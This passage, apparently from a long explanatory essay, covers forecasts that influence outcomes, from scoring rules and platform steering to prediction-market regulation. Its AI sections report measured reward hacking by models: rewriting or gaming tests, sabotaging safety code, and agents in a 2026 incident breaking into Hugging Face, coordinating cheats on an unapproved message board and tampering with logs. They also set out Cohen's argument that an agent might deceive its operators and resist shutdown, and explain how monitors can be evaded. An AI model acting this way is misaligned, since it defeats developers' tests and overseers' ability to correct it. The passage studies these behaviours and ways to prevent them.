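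The company can remove the incentive to steer by choosing partly at random. Suppose it runs the favored campaign 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time, and divides each deduction by the probability of the choice that led to it. The forecaster's expected deduction is then the sum of the deductions for both campaigns, whichever one the company favors, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a principal who wants strict honesty about every action must give every action some chance of being chosen. That may be acceptable for advertising, but a hospital can't knowingly perform the wrong operation on one patient in 20.

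#### Paying the adviser a share of the result

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied decision scoring rules that pay the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out for the principal. If a successful campaign is worth $10,000 to the company, the company could pay the forecaster 1 percent of that, or $100, for a success. The forecaster would expect $50 from radio and $10 from billboards, so it would want the company to choose radio.

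This rule reliably reveals the best action but not its probability, because a forecaster who reported 90 percent for radio would earn the same $50. Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can also get an honest probability for the chosen action by adding a small accuracy bonus. If the bonus in the example were worth up to $30, steering the company to billboards would gain the forecaster at most that much and cost $40 in expected payments. To set the bonus safely, the company must know beforehand that the gap between its options is larger than the bonus.

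The share also gives the forecaster a stake in success, so the company probably won't mind if the forecaster can help the campaign succeed. But the rule works only if the principal can put a value on every outcome, which Hudson regards as a serious obstacle for advanced AI systems. A principal may know what a sale is worth but have no comparable figure for the side effects of a policy.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

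Hudson's alternative doesn't require such a valuation, but it does require at least two forecasters. Each forecaster receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always sum to zero. If everyone is honest, everyone earns zero whichever campaign the company runs, so nobody benefits from steering the company toward the more predictable one.

Suppose Carol and Dan both report 5 percent for radio to get the company to choose billboards. Each earns zero. If Carol switches to an honest 50 percent, and the company acts on the more favorable forecast for each campaign, it will choose radio. Dan's false report is then tested against the result, and he pays Carol an average of $20.25, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Overstating a campaign's chances also loses money. If Dan claims that billboards have an 80 percent chance, the company runs that campaign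 and Dan pays Carol an average of $49.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

#### What zero-sum scoring assumes

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Otherwise, a forecaster can profit by steering the company toward an option that a rival has misjudged. Suppose Carol and Dan both know that radio has a 50 percent chance, but Dan wrongly gives billboards 45 percent. If the company averages their forecasts, Carol can report zero for radio and 10 percent for billboards. The average is then 25 percent for radio and 27.5 percent for billboards, so the company chooses billboards, and Carol earns $12.25 from Dan's mistake. Acting on the most favorable forecast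 would prevent this, but it would also let the most overoptimistic forecaster determine the company's choice.

Zero-sum scoring deters forecasters from using their forecasts to steer the principal's choice, but it doesn't deter them from secretly changing the event by other means. If Carol can make the radio campaign fail, she can report a zero percent chance of success while Dan honestly reports 50 percent, and take $25 from him. It also doesn't offset any bets she has placed elsewhere.

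#### Experiments with AI forecasters

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Neural networks learned to forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated principal used their forecasts to choose an action. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for how their forecasts affected the choice.

Networks trained without a safeguard predicted the actions the principal took very accurately, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all the actions and the principal's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training removed steering that a network had already learned. The version that compared two different forecasts from the same network removed it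 faster than just taking away the reward for steering.

The simulation shows what happens when training rewards influence directly, but not how often ordinary training would produce the same behavior. Hudson lists several ways the behavior could arise unintentionally. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep the best-scoring models. A model trained only on past events might also start to use its influence once people act on its forecasts.

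A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an AI forecaster could change a real event it was scored on. The search did not cover news reports or other publications, so such an experiment may exist. The closest match was Hudson's simulation, dated December 2024. An obvious next test would be to compare a forecasting system's errors on questions whose outcomes its published answers can affect with its errors on questions whose outcomes they can't.

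### How far a platform can steer people

A digital platform makes millions of small forecasts about what people will click, watch or buy, and arranges its pages accordingly. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a platform to profit from this. It can learn what people already want, or it can steer them toward behavior that is easier to predict or earns more money.

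They define performative power as the most that a platform could change people's behavior, on average, through any action available to it:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)].

Here z is a person's behavior now, z_f is what it would be if the platform took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. Suppose an action would make half of a video site's viewers watch an hour more a day and the other half an hour less. Total viewing would not change, but the site's performative power would still be at least one hour, because the definition counts changes in both directions.

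If P is close to zero, the platform can do little better than learn from existing data. Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits the accuracy the platform could gain by steering, provided that small changes in behavior cause only small changes in its score. Like the gap between q' and q for a single event, P measures how much the platform could influence a population, whatever it intends. In their model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

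The effect of any one action is a lower bound on P, so an investigator doesn't need to test every action. The investigator can measure that effect without knowing how the platform's algorithm works. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), investigators can use the measure before an event, to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause a particular change, as well as afterward.

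#### Moving the top search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such influence in web search. The background was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results.

Researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page each time a participant searched. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google. In its usual place, the top result received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 percent. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. When it was moved down one place on a page with a shopping box, and so appeared below both ads and boxes, it received 66 percent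 fewer clicks than when it stayed first on a page without them.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so using clicks to judge a search engine's ranking could support several different rankings. But Google's own first choice attracted more clicks at the top than the other results did there, so the engine was both predicting what people wanted and influencing what they chose.

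The random assignment makes the effect of position convincing, although the researchers recruited the participants personally. The Commission's evidence showed a similar drop for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. The experiment measured which link people clicked after a search, so it can't show whether repeated exposure changes what they want.

### When a recommender changes its users

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, could gain more from lasting changes to that person's tastes. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to watch a comedy or a political video. If the system is scored on predicting that choice, its expected Brier deduction is $25 on a $100 scale. If months of recommendations narrow the viewer's tastes until they choose politics 90 percent of the time, the system's predictions become more accurate and the expected deduction falls to $9.

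Concern about this is older than the evidence cited here. In 2022 Hardt and colleagues suggested that a platform could recommend addictive videos to increase viewing, or reward creators for consistency so that their audiences became more predictable. They were illustrating what the theory allows and did not report a platform doing either. Earlier, in 2018, Raluca Ursu used randomly ordered results from the travel site Expedia to study how position affects people's immediate behavior, rather than their lasting preferences.

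A later experiment tested whether a feed can change how people feel. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on the social network X as participants scrolled, increasing or decreasing their exposure to posts expressing hostility between political parties. According to the paper, this altered affective polarization, the tendency to dislike people on the other political side.

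The experiment changed an attitude, which is stronger evidence of influence than a change in clicks. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so it shows that a ranking can change users' attitudes, not that X's own system had learned to do so. To show that, a study would have to compare users' preferences under X's ranking with their preferences under a ranking that had no reward for changing them.

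A platform can select for steering even if nobody designs a system to steer users. Many companies test two versions of a system on randomly chosen users and keep the one that produces more viewing. A version that changes its users so that they are easier to keep watching will win if the change happens during the test. A one-week test would miss changes in taste that take months. A longer test would measure those changes better, but a company that used it to pick the winner would also favor versions that cause them.

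## Checking whether a trained AI system will interfere with its own reward

A company that keeps whichever recommender produces the most viewing is using a simple form of reinforcement learning. A system trained this way can score highly without doing what the developer intended, which is called reward hacking. Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the system interferes with the reward process itself.

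The break-even condition needs only small changes. Take a programming task that pays a reward of 1 if the tests report success and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt passes with probability q, and a shortcut passes with probability q'. If training charges nothing for effort, k and c drop out. If the developer catches a shortcut with probability d, withholds the reward and deducts a penalty F, the shortcut earns more on average when

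(1 − d)q' − dF > q.

The chance of detection needed for honesty to earn more reward than a shortcut therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is. The values below are for a shortcut that works 60 percent of the time.

| Honest success rate | Detection needed with no penalty | Detection needed with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | None |
| 50% | 17% | 6% |
| 20% | 67% | 25% |
| 5% | 92% | 34% |

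A monitor that is good enough for easy tasks can be far too weak for hard ones.

Training has the same effect even if the system never makes this calculation. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds of a behavior by e^Δ, where Δ is its average reward minus that of the alternative. An undetected shortcut that starts as one attempt in 10,000 makes up half of all attempts after 17 rounds if honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time. If they succeed 50 percent of the time, it takes 93 rounds, and if they succeed 90 percent of the time, the shortcut gets rarer. Training can't reinforce a shortcut that the system never tries, so the effort needed to find one matters as well as the effort needed to use it.

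### Tampering with the function, its inputs or its feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies tampering by what the agent alters. The agent can alter the reward function, which is usually a computer program, or the information that the function receives. People often train or update the function with their feedback, and the paper counts interfering with that feedback as a form of tampering with the function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists feedback tampering as a separate class.

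The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The developer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

In the version with a changeable reward function, the program has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each of which can be +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong, so the program rewards the agent for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a user in the grid, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a particular tile. With one diamond and two rocks in reach, the agent has the following options.

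| What the agent does | Reward it receives per step | Reward the developer intended |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, then gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |

The second row is feedback tampering, and the third is direct tampering with the function. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the third. If it has to give up ten steps of honest reward to flip the setting, it still gains overall when more than five steps remain afterward. Longer tasks therefore give the agent more reason to tamper, much as a larger position gives a bettor more reason to change the outcome.

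Input tampering changes the information the reward function receives, not the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward program share a camera that shows four nearby tiles, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the picture. It scores highest by filling the picture with fakes and going to the goal area. The person who apparently heated the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport also tampered with an input.

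The fake diamonds also block the agent's own view, which is a disadvantage if it still needs to see. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward program its own camera removes this disadvantage, making tampering more attractive. A separate camera is therefore an improvement only if the agent can't reach it.

Some reward hacking involves no tampering. If the program gives too much reward for a situation the developer didn't consider, the agent can seek out that situation without touching the program or its camera. Whether a behavior counts as tampering depends on what the developer assumed the agent would leave alone, so an assessor has to write down those assumptions before classifying any behavior.

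### Would an advanced agent seek control of its reward?

Everitt and colleagues use causal graphs like those used to distinguish observation incentives from intervention incentives. These graphs can rule out a reason for an agent to tamper with its reward, but they can't show that an agent with such a reason will act on it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper, and that the result would be catastrophic.

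Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument in The Conversation with the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. Either reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

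The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen expects this of agents that have to work out new tasks as they come up. An agent trained for one narrow task may not need to.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
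3. The agent doesn't start out almost certain that reward follows the box. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on planet Earth.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could learn from them.
5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
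6. The agent would win a contest against people who tried to stop it.

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a 1 percent chance, testing that explanation means giving up one unit of reward, and control of the camera would add 0.3 units per step. The test's expected gain exceeds the one unit given up if the agent plans more than about 333 steps ahead. If it plans five steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.015 units.

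The catastrophe comes from the last two assumptions. People would shut down an agent they caught covering its camera, so Cohen thinks such a small intervention is a bad plan for an agent that wants long-run reward. In the break-even condition, dF stays very large until the agent can prevent the shutdown. After that, more energy and resources can always make its control a little more secure, and people need those resources to live. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the prospect of tampering later gives an agent a reason to protect itself and deceive its operators now.

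The argument is hard to test because it implies that a far-sighted agent would behave well until it could win. Years of good behavior would therefore be only weak evidence against it. Crude, visible reward hacking isn't much evidence for it either, because the kind of agent Cohen describes would avoid getting caught.

#### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the assumption that training on reward produces an agent that wants reward. In the learning methods Turner discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, if a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash, picking it up and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening. But it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, and if it pressed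 the button itself, it would become a robot that no longer puts trash away.

Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every reward in training comes from reaching a red object, agents that want to reach red objects do as well as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people want other things.

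Turner argues that mathematical results guaranteeing a reward-maximizing policy don't show that a trained system will interfere with its reward, because they apply to agents that explore every option thoroughly. A robot can't explore that way, since it would soon destroy itself if it tried every action once. Similarly, a person on the other side of the world from a rewarding drug doesn't become addicted just by working out that the drug would be rewarding.

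Cohen replies that some agents have to learn their goal as they go. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games needs to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. If it can alter that observation, the argument applies whatever the observation is called. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

Turner and Cohen disagree less than they seem to, because Turner is mostly describing systems whose goals form during training, while Cohen is describing systems that keep working out their goals from a signal afterward. An assessor can ask which account better fits a given system. Turner's better fits a chess program or a robot that has finished training. A general-purpose agent that takes on unfamiliar tasks and checks its progress against a visible score is closer to Cohen's.

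Language models complicate Turner's account because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has, which was not possible with the trash robot. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analyzed this case.

An early experiment gives Turner some support. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to its own reward function. The model altered the function in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

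Whether a system is pursuing reward or has only learned a habit of cheating matters for predicting what it will do in new situations. A habit should carry over mainly to situations that resemble training, while a system pursuing reward would look for shortcuts nobody has seen before. The distinction may not matter to a developer with a broken test suite.

### Trading agents that discovered manipulation

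Simulated markets offer a cleaner test of whether a learning system will find a manipulation by itself. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) built a market in which one trader, the manipulator, had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from trades. The other traders followed simple fixed rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a simple rule or a strategy learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error.

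The manipulator earned less from trading, and the market's total surplus from trading also fell. But the manipulator gained so much on its outside holdings that the traders' combined surplus rose. The cost fell on the market and on anyone outside it who held the opposite position on the benchmark. Human traders who manipulate a settlement price accept the same kind of trading loss.

A firm that trained such an agent to maximize profit might be delighted with it. The agent did what it was rewarded for, so the firm would see no reward hacking, and an assessor checking for tampering with the firm's own software would find none. An assessor who cares about the market has to examine what the agent's profit depends on.

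Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, examined when a learning system is likely to discover how to manipulate prices. After calculating that manipulation could be profitable in their simulated market, they compared two methods of finding it from the same amount of data. The first method estimated how trades move prices and used the estimates to work out a strategy. The second used a reinforcement learning agent that had no model of the market.

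| Volatility of the market | Result |
|---|---|
| Low | The method with a market model did better |
| Intermediate | The learning agent found profitable manipulation, even with quite limited data |
| High | Neither method found it |

Volatility probably matters because it hides the effect of the agent's own trades. If so, the agents in the volatile market failed to manipulate it only because they couldn't tell what worked, and they might have learned to with more data. Noise makes manipulation harder to learn, but the agent still has an incentive to do it.

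### How often current systems cheat

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their reward, but that is no longer true. Measurements since 2025 come mainly from language models working as agents on programming tasks, where they can often access the scoring program.

#### METR's tests of o3

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested o3, then a leading OpenAI model. The model hacked the reward in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, METR's broad collection of tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

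This fits the break-even condition, but it doesn't show which term was responsible. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made a shortcut easier to find. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. On RE-Bench, people read every run in the three task groups where they had already found cheating, which turned up many more cases.

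METR compared its two detection methods on runs by an older model. An AI monitor found four hacks, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, including two that the monitor also found. If the methods miss hacks independently, the standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2, or 6, so both methods probably missed about one. Five cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and METR thinks its counts may be much too low.

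Ignorance of the developer's wishes doesn't explain the behavior. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On one task, METR added various instructions to the prompt, including one not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions made almost no difference. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 48 to 85 percent.

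METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although people earned more for higher scores. They presumably had scruples and cared about their reputations. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Because the tests didn't reward o3 for its scores, METR treats the cheating as a habit that carried over from training to similar tasks. Changing the payoffs in a test may have little effect on such a habit, but changing them in training could have prevented it.

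#### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

In their benchmark *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to recognize by changing the tests on programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No program can both follow the instructions and pass the tests, so q is zero and every pass comes from a shortcut. On one version built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time.

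They also varied access to the tests, and cheating nearly disappeared when the model couldn't see them. The tasks stayed the same, so this result is better evidence than METR's comparison for how the difficulty of the shortcut affects cheating. However, hiding the tests also makes honest work harder, because a model trying to solve an ordinary task honestly uses them to find its mistakes.

The benchmark shows that models often cheat when honest success is impossible, but it doesn't show how the rate of cheating changes as tasks get harder, for example as the chance of honest success falls from 80 to 20 percent. Some models may also have decided that the tests took priority over the instructions, which would be a poor choice but not quite the same as cheating.

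#### What cheating in training can lead to

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards its cheating. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 percent of the time.

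The documents made the shortcuts much easier to find, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a model would start cheating without such help. It does show that the harm may extend well beyond a few bad programs. An assessor who counts only the direct harm from a faulty score will underestimate how much reward hacking harms the developer.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, its other bad behavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, probably because it no longer learned to treat its own cheating as breaking rules. The model still cheated, so this change doesn't help a developer who needs the tasks done properly.

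#### Agents that shared a cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheated results, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly separate environment, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

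The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This resembles the experiment in Cohen's argument, in which the agent investigates what its reward depends on. But the agents were taking a hacking test and may have regarded unusual methods as part of the exercise, so the attack doesn't show that they wanted reward for its own sake.

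The message board let agents share the work of finding a cheat. If finding one takes as much work as 100 honest attempts, no single agent with one task should bother. If 1,200 agents share that work, each agent's share is a twelfth of an attempt. A match fixer's cost per match falls in the same way when one corrupt official can influence many matches. An assessor who tests one agent at a time would miss the effect of sharing.

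The agents may have cheated because the test was hard, but nobody ran the same agents on an easier test, or without the message board, to see whether they would have behaved differently. The three investigators were studying something that had already happened, and they had a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

#### Cheap shortcuts and hard tasks

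Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that agents cheat more when the shortcut takes less effort. The main support is the large drop in cheating when the tests were hidden. The evidence that agents cheat more on harder tasks is weaker. A developer could settle the question for a particular system by giving it easy and hard versions of the same tasks, with the scorer visible in half the runs of each version. Distinguishing a cheating rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 200 runs per group, ten times as many as METR used for each instruction.

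### Training that removes the incentive

METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor detects during training can teach a system to cheat in ways the monitor misses. For example, a crude shortcut might earn a reward of 1 on 90 percent of attempts and a subtle one on 60 percent, while honest work succeeds on 40 percent. Without a monitor, training favors the crude shortcut. If a monitor catches 80 percent of the crude attempts and 10 percent of the subtle ones, and cancels their reward, the average rewards fall to 0.18 and 0.54. Training then favors the subtle shortcut, which is harder to detect and still earns more than honest work. METR prefers to use what the monitor finds to fix the scoring function.

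Other remedies try to make tampering worthless, so that less depends on catching it.

#### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent can evaluate its plans with its current reward function instead of the one it will have later. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the current settings give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent flips the diamond setting and gathers everything, the current settings still count the rocks as +2 and the diamond as −1, for a total of 1 per step. Gathering only the rocks scores 2 per step, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

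But these settings are wrong, and the developer also wants the agent to accept a correction. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs. An agent that considers how a new reward function would change its later behavior will avoid the user and go on gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as if it will always keep its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

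The second design doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. It may waste effort by moving rocks into the goal area and then having to remove them after the correction. It has no incentive to tamper with the function only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent, the agent may have a reason to change it.

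This approach doesn't stop the agent from faking its camera picture. To address that, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to the lens knows that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward. But the developer then needs a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and an agent may still get reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets.

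#### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other.

Suppose an honest action deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the system records at that moment. Under ordinary training, tampering receives 10 and honesty receives 1, so training favors tampering. Now suppose the action the agent carries out is chosen separately from the action it asks about. If it carries out tampering 20 percent of the time, that adds an average of 2 to the approval of every action it asks about. Honesty then averages 3 and tampering averages 2, so training favors honesty by 1 point, the same as the difference in the approval they deserve.

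The supervisor has to judge actions that nobody has carried out, which is harder than looking at a result. The added 10s make the feedback noisier, which slows learning. The method also relies on tampering to raise all approvals equally, so it fails if the agent can corrupt the feedback so that only tampering gets a high score.

#### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent cheating that takes several steps. It uses the weakness in Cohen's fourth assumption, since an agent that doesn't plan for later rewards has no reason to take steps to control them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and a supervisor's judgment of whether it will be useful later.

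In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. If the program passes careful tests half the time and easy tests every time, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.5 for careful tests and 1 for easy ones. MONA instead credits that step using the rating of a supervisor who reads the tests. If the supervisor gives careful tests 0.8 and easy ones 0.2, careful tests earn more credit. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA did not learn to write easy tests.

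MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and the model may learn to write steps that merely look good to the supervisor. The larger drawback is reduced performance. A model trained on final results can discover a good plan that no person would have thought of, but a model trained with MONA gets no credit for an early step unless the supervisor can see its value. This may matter very little on tasks where people already know what good work looks like, but if the developer wanted the system because it could find better plans than people can, MONA gives up much of that advantage.

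## Choosing a safeguard

MONA and decoupled approval protect a developer by changing what earns reward. A principal who pays people can also change the payment formula or try to change another term in the break-even condition, N(q' − q) > c + dF − k.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to list the contract | Stake (N), to zero | The same bet on another platform |
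| Cap positions, as baseball did for single pitches | Stake (N) | Several accounts, or friends who bet |
| Bar people with influence from trading | Stake (N), for them | Friends who bet |
| Settle on an average price or several instruments | Cost (c) of moving the record | Changes to the event itself |
| Monitor trades and check identities | Detection (d) | Acts that look normal |
| Impose fines, repayment and trading bans | Penalty (F) | People who expect to get away with it |
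| Publish data that make research cheaper | Cost of information (k) | People who already know enough |
| Pay more when the wanted event occurs | Payoff formula | Stakes outside the score |
| Score forecasters against each other | Payoff formula | Secret changes to the event |
| Train an AI system on approval of its steps | Payoff formula | Steps that only look good |

Some of these safeguards also hurt honest forecasters. A position cap reduces what anyone can earn from research, and refusing to list the contract removes the reward entirely. A second thermometer or an identity check barely affects honest forecasters, so it makes sense to try measures like these first.

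### Banning the contract or punishing the conduct

Lawyers disagree about whether to remove the stake or raise the expected penalty. Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to presume against listing any contract whose outcome a market participant can materially influence. They take the idea from life insurance.

A person has an insurable interest in someone's life if they would suffer a loss from that person's death. Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774 voided policies held by people without such an interest, and capped payouts at the value of the interest. A widow who depended on her husband's income uses the payout to replace it, while a stranger with the same policy only gains from his death. The Act voided the stranger's policy without anyone having to wait for a murder or prove a plan to commit one.

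The limit on the payout matters as much as the ban on strangers. An owner who insures a $200,000 house for its full value gains nothing by burning it down. If the policy paid twice the value, the owner would gain $200,000 from the fire.

Macey and Enriques think event contracts should also be banned because little would be lost. By their figures, all the outstanding contracts on Kalshi and on Polymarket's US platform are together worth less than $500 million, which is too little to justify a large team of investigators. A ban also means that nobody has to prove whether a pitcher threw a ball deliberately or by mistake, because no exchange would offer a bet on the pitch.

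An exchange could overcome their presumption with independent verification, position limits or a ban on trading by the people involved. They would allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, although only 12 people vote on them, because businesses need to hedge against rate changes. They also worry less about reality shows and magazine awards, where few people control the result but rigging is easy to detect.

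The insurance analogy is imperfect. Applied literally, the insurance rule would void nearly every event contract, since most traders would lose nothing from the event itself. Macey and Enriques instead ask whether a trader can influence the event. American law also lets the owner of a valid life insurance policy sell it to a stranger, who then gains from an early death. Traders often resell event contracts, so checking only the first buyer would achieve little.

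The 1774 limit on payouts carries over better. Hanson follows the same principle in proposing to let employees bet against a project only up to the value of their bonus for finishing it.

#### The case for listing and punishing

Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, who teach business law at Indiana University, would keep the contracts and punish anyone who rigs an outcome. According to Macey and Enriques, the three would treat rigging as a violation in itself and enforce the rule aggressively.

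The best argument in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is that a ban on the contract also stops people who have done nothing wrong. The post describes a 21-year-old who traveled to the 2026 Super Bowl and timed rehearsals of the national anthem with a stopwatch from outside the stadium. He stole nothing and deceived nobody, and he reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on the anthem's length.

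The singer controls how long the anthem lasts, so Macey and Enriques would presumably exclude a contract on its length. But hardly anybody needs a forecast of that length, so the example is better evidence that the trader behaved fairly than that the market was worth having.

Chakraborty and Das mention a more important case, in which congressional staff may know more than the public about how a key vote will go and may also be able to influence it. Many businesses would value a good forecast of the vote. If exchanges refuse to list the contract, businesses lose that forecast, and if exchanges list it but bar the staff from trading, the forecast will lack some of the best information.

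A ban can also remove a useful hedge. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) argues that event contracts let people hedge against events that no traditional financial instrument covers. For example, a small supplier that will lose $5,000 if its customer's product launch slips could buy contracts that pay if the launch is late. The supplier has the kind of interest that insurance law requires. But thin markets limit this use, and Macey and Enriques add that a contract rarely matches a firm's loss. Those are good reasons to put a low value on hedging today, but they would carry less weight if the markets grew.

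Turk, Holden and Haugh also point out that several bodies can already punish misconduct. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and the use of confidential information in breach of a duty. Platforms can suspend traders, and employers can forbid staff to bet on company matters. In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts tied to their employers.

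Whether to ban a contract or punish people who manipulate its outcome depends on how likely they are to be caught and how valuable the forecast is. Manipulation of a single pitch is hard to catch and a forecast of it has little value, so there is little reason to offer the bet. A forecast of a vote in Congress is valuable and many people watch the outcome, which makes punishment more attractive than a ban.

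Macey and Enriques's definition doesn't mention the size of the stake, although they would let an exchange overcome the presumption if stakes were very low. They treat a contract on whether SpaceX and Tesla will merge as a problem of confidential information rather than control. Yet the executives who negotiate a merger could decide how that contract pays, but have far more at stake in the merger than they could win in a thin market. That is probably why the contract seems less worrying than one on a single word.

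#### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

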